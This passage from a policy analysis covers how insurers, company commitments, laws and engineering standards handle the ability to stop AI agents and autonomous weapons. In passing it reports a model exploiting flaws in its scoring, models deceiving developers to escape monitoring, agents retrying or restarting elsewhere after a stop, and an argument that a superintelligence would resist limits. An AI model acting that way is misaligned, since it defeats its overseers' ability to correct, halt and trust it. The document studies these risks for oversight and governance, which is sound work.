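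An insurer could require a proof as a condition of cover or charge less for a machine that has one. Suppose a tenth of the accidents in the earlier example happen because software mishandles a stop order. Ruling these out would save $10 an hour in expected harm, compared with $50 for a capable supervisor. But the supervisor costs $30 for every hour of operation, whereas one proof covers every copy of the software. For a fleet that runs a million hours a year, the proof would prevent $10 million in expected harm a year, so it could easily pay for itself. The insurer would need claims data to know whether the share is a tenth or a hundredth.

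The insurer might also write the proof's assumptions into the policy and refuse to pay when one of them fails. This would encourage the deployer to check the drone's brakes and load, but it would leave an injured bystander without compensation in the accidents that the proof doesn't cover. Britain's 2018 Act handles a similar problem with software updates. The insurer compensates other people first, and can then recover the money from a policyholder who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The same arrangement would work for a proof's assumptions.

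## Industry commitments, standards and proposals for controllable designs

Courts and insurers usually examine human control after something has gone wrong. Companies have promised in advance to keep their systems controllable, and lawmakers and standards bodies have written rules on human control. These commitments and rules differ in what they require, whom they apply to, and how anyone would detect a breach.

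### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

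1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according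 to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

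It should therefore be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and asking it to examine only a few of them. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may perform them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

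The accord also has no provision for halting an AI system, according to Perez. A company could set up all four layers around an agent that its operators can't stop, as long as the internal minimum standards don't cover stopping.

### Promises to hold a model back

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made a more specific promise. Each would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one.

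Perez compares the current frameworks of three leading developers. Google DeepMind commits to withholding a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Anthropic's policy describes three scenarios for what its competitors are doing and commits the company to delay "as needed" in two of them. All three frameworks concern the decision to develop or release a model, and none covers stopping one that is already running.

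In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued to develop it. This may have complied with the framework, but outsiders could hardly judge because they didn't have the test results or a say in which safeguards were strong enough.

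Outsiders may not see when a company keeps a promise to pause, in which case they also can't tell when it breaks one. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some training in February, after a model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and had frozen part of its training setup in April. It had announced neither delay at the time.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own models, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would work mostly on particular problems and within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. He set no measure of how much autonomy is too much, so it's hard to say what would break this commitment. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, is more useful. According to Perez, it requires developers to make sure that overseers can understand when and how to interrupt a system, to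 have a plan for returning to an earlier version, and to state how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere. An auditor could check that last figure by timing it. However, the standard assumes that a system can be interrupted and doesn't require anyone to build that ability.

### Robots and weapons

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They promised to review customers' plans where possible, and said they did not object to the technologies that governments already use to defend themselves. A photograph can easily show that a robot is armed, but not whether its maker helped, and the pledge does not bind a customer who adds a rifle after the sale. The pledge also covers only weapons, and whether a robot is armed does not determine whether it obeys its operator.

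The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, addresses control directly. Designers of autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" leaves a great deal open. Another of its requirements is far more exact. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator. An engineer could write this in temporal logic almost word for word, with ∨ for "or":

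`G ((time up ∨ outside area) → (break off ∨ ask operator))`

Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The people who would notice a breach therefore work for the department that might commit it. No treaty on autonomous weapons yet provides for outside oversight.

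A supplier can also set limits by contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use. Anthropic refused, arguing that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

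OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. The agreement bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could loosen this limit without renegotiating the contract. Anthropic's limit was stronger because the department could not loosen it this way, but the company lost a customer over it. Either limit would also be hard to enforce from outside the department, because a supplier may not see what a classified system does with its model.

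### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to build in the means of human oversight. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and interrupt the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Once the postponed rules apply, the deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed.

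The postponed dates are December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Military systems are exempt. Cars and civil aircraft have their own approval rules, to which the EU will have to add similar requirements. Article 14 therefore doesn't directly cover most of the machines that engineers have verified.

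Perez describes how a breach would be discovered. Before the sale, the provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and authorities can restrict or recall a product if that documentation is missing. After the sale, the deployer has to notice the danger and tell the provider and the authorities. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped, and public authorities may not press the stop button themselves.

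A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially changes it, becomes its provider and takes on that responsibility under the Act. The original provider must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly to help show that the system meets the rules. The new provider may therefore have a legal duty to act but no way to switch the model off.

The phrase "safe state" is the hardest part to apply. A train can usually stop safely where it is, but an agent that stops after 12 of 20 linked payments may leave the firm's accounts in a worse state than if it had made all of them or none. The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

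### Two standards for engineers

Technical standards can supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It treats control as transferable between a machine and a person or another system. Engineers who follow it consider whether the machine's state is observable, how the machine moves from one state to another, and what drawbacks a transfer of control has. In the drone example, the drawbacks would include the seconds the operator needs to understand the situation and the distance the drone travels in that time. The specification also covers testing and verification.

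IEEE 7009, published in 2024, provides methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms, which bring an autonomous system to a safe condition when something fails, and for measuring how well they work. With these measurements, a buyer can compare two drones without relying on promises of "robust" controls.

Both standards are voluntary, and neither sets the deadline or the acceptable failure rate for a particular machine. A regulator, insurer or customer can make them binding through a rule or contract, but would then have to specify those numbers.

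Other standards in Perez's survey require less detail. The general AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 only offers guidance on turning features off. The risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system to be "in place and applied", and someone could at least check whether that condition is met.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven.

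| Rule | Who can or must stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | overseers and deployers can halt a high-risk system; authorities can take it off the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | the head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | after a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; authorities can order a suspension |
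| Korea's Framework Act on AI | a minister can order an operator to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat; regulators can order a stop |
| California's AI Transparency Act | a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content |

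Only the first three reach a system that is running. The others cut off a service or a customer.

The count depends on what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and roughly a dozen more are voluntary. The survey also leaves out rules for older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Texas, for example, must suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't in a safe condition to operate. "Seven of forty" therefore understates the law on stopping robotaxis. The figure is a better guide for AI agents, which have no older body of law.

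Even a binding rule may fail to stop an agent, because no single switch controls all of it. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene. For the agent that pays a firm's invoices, they look like this:

| Where someone stops it | Who usually controls this | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the model | model provider | payments already ordered go through |
| the connection to the bank | deployer | the agent tries again or finds another route |
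| the server that runs the agent | deployer or cloud company | the agent starts again on another server |
| the servers that run the model | model provider | the agent's program keeps running, with orders outstanding |
| the processors | chip maker or regulator | export controls decide who may buy them, not what they run |
| the power supply | utility or data centre | the logs may be damaged, and past payments stand |

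No rule in the survey covers the last two places or the servers, and none coordinates a stop in several places at once. A proof that one of these switches works therefore covers only part of the agent.

Many of the rules also let the company decide when to stop. New York and California define a reportable incident quite precisely, and include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But the agencies that receive the reports gain no power to halt the model.

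The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to remain able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill doesn't set a sequence for the steps or cover servers and power. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that required a "full shutdown" capability, but the governor vetoed it.

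### A duty to stay able to stop

Perez proposes a general duty to preserve the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. A public authority would have emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, such as servers. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide. Since stops sometimes fail, society would also need fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

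No such system was in place in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The government relied on export control law because no law on stopping AI existed. If Anthropic had been required to prepare finer controls in advance, most users might have kept their access. Such a requirement could also have specified what evidence the government needed and what the company had to show before restarting. Perez finds that existing rules barely address either point.

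The 2026 Singapore Consensus reaches a similar position from the technical side. Its ten principles for managing agents include both interruptibility and human oversight, so a working stop mechanism alone doesn't satisfy them. The document divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects because none can secure an agent alone. It records agreement among more than a hundred contributors but is not binding.

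### Aguirre's limit on what companies build

Perez and the Singapore Consensus assume that people will build very capable agents and then need to stop them. Aguirre would rather companies not build the least controllable kind at all. *Keep the Future Human* singles out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent, but it is narrow and acts only when asked. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. Aguirre considers systems with one or two of these properties much easier to manage, and would put the heaviest restrictions on those with all three.

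The proposal includes a hard cap on computing power, at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it, but regulators can count it because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips.

The other part is strict liability for developers and operators of systems with all three properties. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties would fall under ordinary fault-based law. In the earlier example, a firm hired a capable supervisor only if it paid for more than 60 per cent of the harm. Strict liability raises the share a firm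 pays, and joint liability helps when the firm that ran the system is too small to pay. These rules also give companies a reason to leave out autonomy that their products don't need.

*Control Inversion* argues that a superintelligent system would act much faster than its overseers and in ways they couldn't follow, so they would have to rely on its own account of what it was doing. The paper also argues that almost any goal would give the system a reason to avoid being limited. Competing companies and states would keep handing it decisions, because those that insisted on checking them would fall behind. Control would then pass to the system gradually, even if nobody decided to give it up.

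Some of these steps are better supported than others. Thorstad disputes the claim that such a system would resist limits, arguing that trained models may care about what people ask of them. The claims about speed and delegation don't depend on hostile AI, and records from robotaxis and coding agents already show deployers reducing supervision to save time. This evidence supports the worry about delegation, but it comes from much weaker systems that their owners can still switch off, so it doesn't establish that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Aguirre's policy requires only the weaker premise that nobody yet knows how to keep control and that the consequences of being wrong would be enormous.

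### Lost benefits, absent competitors and vague terms

On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on a technology he compared with the industrial revolution. The worry that Aguirre's cap would sacrifice benefits is serious. A general system that works for days without help might find treatments that narrower tools would miss, and people would die waiting for them. Aguirre replies that specialised tools can deliver most of the benefits. That may be true of protein design, but nobody can know whether it is true of research that combines many fields, and much of the commercial value of agents lies in their autonomy. His reply supports a delay more convincingly than a permanent limit.

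The worry has little force against a duty to keep the ability to shut a system down. For a system that works well, the only drawback of a stop mechanism is the cost of building and testing it. Using the mechanism wrongly or too broadly can still do damage, as the June withdrawal did. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which seems a sensible condition for any law of this kind.

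A company that limits itself may also fall behind competitors that don't. Microsoft and Amazon are outside the accord, as is every Chinese developer, and Anthropic's own policy takes its competitors' behaviour into account. The risk is greatest for promises to pause, since a company can lose customers with each month of delay. A stop mechanism costs roughly the same however many customers the product has, so a company gives up little by building one even if its competitors don't. Statutes and liability also apply to companies that sign nothing. They apply only within a jurisdiction, but that jurisdiction can impose them on anyone who sells there, as the EU does.

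Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, doubts that it is wise to put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg answers that the accord is "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn the steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers it a positive step that leaves questions unanswered.

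Early standards are often vague, and six competitors can agree on general terms faster than on exact ones. But the companies will have written their minimum standards by 31 January 2027 and could publish them, which would give critics something definite to argue with. If the standards stay internal, a company can rewrite them whenever it is about to fail to meet them.

### Audits and published proofs

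Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose business ties to the company they audit, explain their methods and submit their work to outside review. Reports should state what the auditor examined and left out. One new scheme for AI agents adds quarterly technical tests, because an annual audit may describe a version that no customer still uses. To test human control, an auditor could press the stop button unannounced during normal operation, which is simpler than reading policies. The auditor would record how long the system took to halt, what it had already started, and whether the person on duty knew where the button was.

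A company could also publish an exact specification and a proof. For the invoice agent, it might promise:

`G (stop → F≤5 (¬pay W restart))`

Here "pay" means that the agent's software sends a payment order. Whenever the operator presses stop, the software stops sending orders within five seconds and sends no more until a person restarts it. Anyone could see what this guarantee covers and what it leaves out, such as orders the bank has already received.

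The company would publish the specification, the code of the stop mechanism and the proof. It could keep the model secret, because a proof in the style of containment verification holds whatever the model proposes. Outsiders would rerun the proof checker. The auditor would then check that the code in use has the same fingerprint as the published code, and look for routes to the bank that bypass the stop mechanism. The auditor would therefore answer a few factual questions instead of giving a general opinion on whether the controls are robust. None of the documents described here requires a company to do this.

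### Tamper-proof records of human decisions

A proof about software can't show whether people kept a promise about their own conduct. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann faced this problem in 2013 when they considered how states could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in a few lines of code that no army will show to inspectors. They proposed that states keep tamper-proof records showing that a person made each decision to attack.

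The method relies on the same kind of fingerprint that protects approval records in agent software. When an operator orders a strike, the system stores what the operator saw, the order and the time, and computes the record's fingerprint. The state keeps the record secret but immediately sends the fingerprint to an international body. If another state later alleges that the strike was autonomous, inspectors ask for that one record and check it against the fingerprint. An altered record wouldn't match, and a record invented afterwards would have no fingerprint from the day of the strike.

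Inspectors could also choose records at random. If 1 attack in 100 had no human decision behind it, a sample of 300 records would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one such attack. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 records for the same chance.

The sample can include only attacks that the state recorded. To find unrecorded attacks, inspectors would have to compare the records with the number of missiles used or the damage on the ground, much as Metere compares an agent's log with the changes the agent made. A state could also have its software generate the order and enter an officer's name. Secure devices that only the officer can operate make this harder, but a determined government could still do it because it controls both the devices and the officer.

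A genuine record doesn't show that the officer thought about the decision, but its timestamps provide some evidence. If one officer approved 60 strikes in an hour, they spent at most a minute on each, on average. Those approvals would still comply with a rule that a person must decide on every attack, so a treaty would also have to limit how many attacks one person may approve in a given time.
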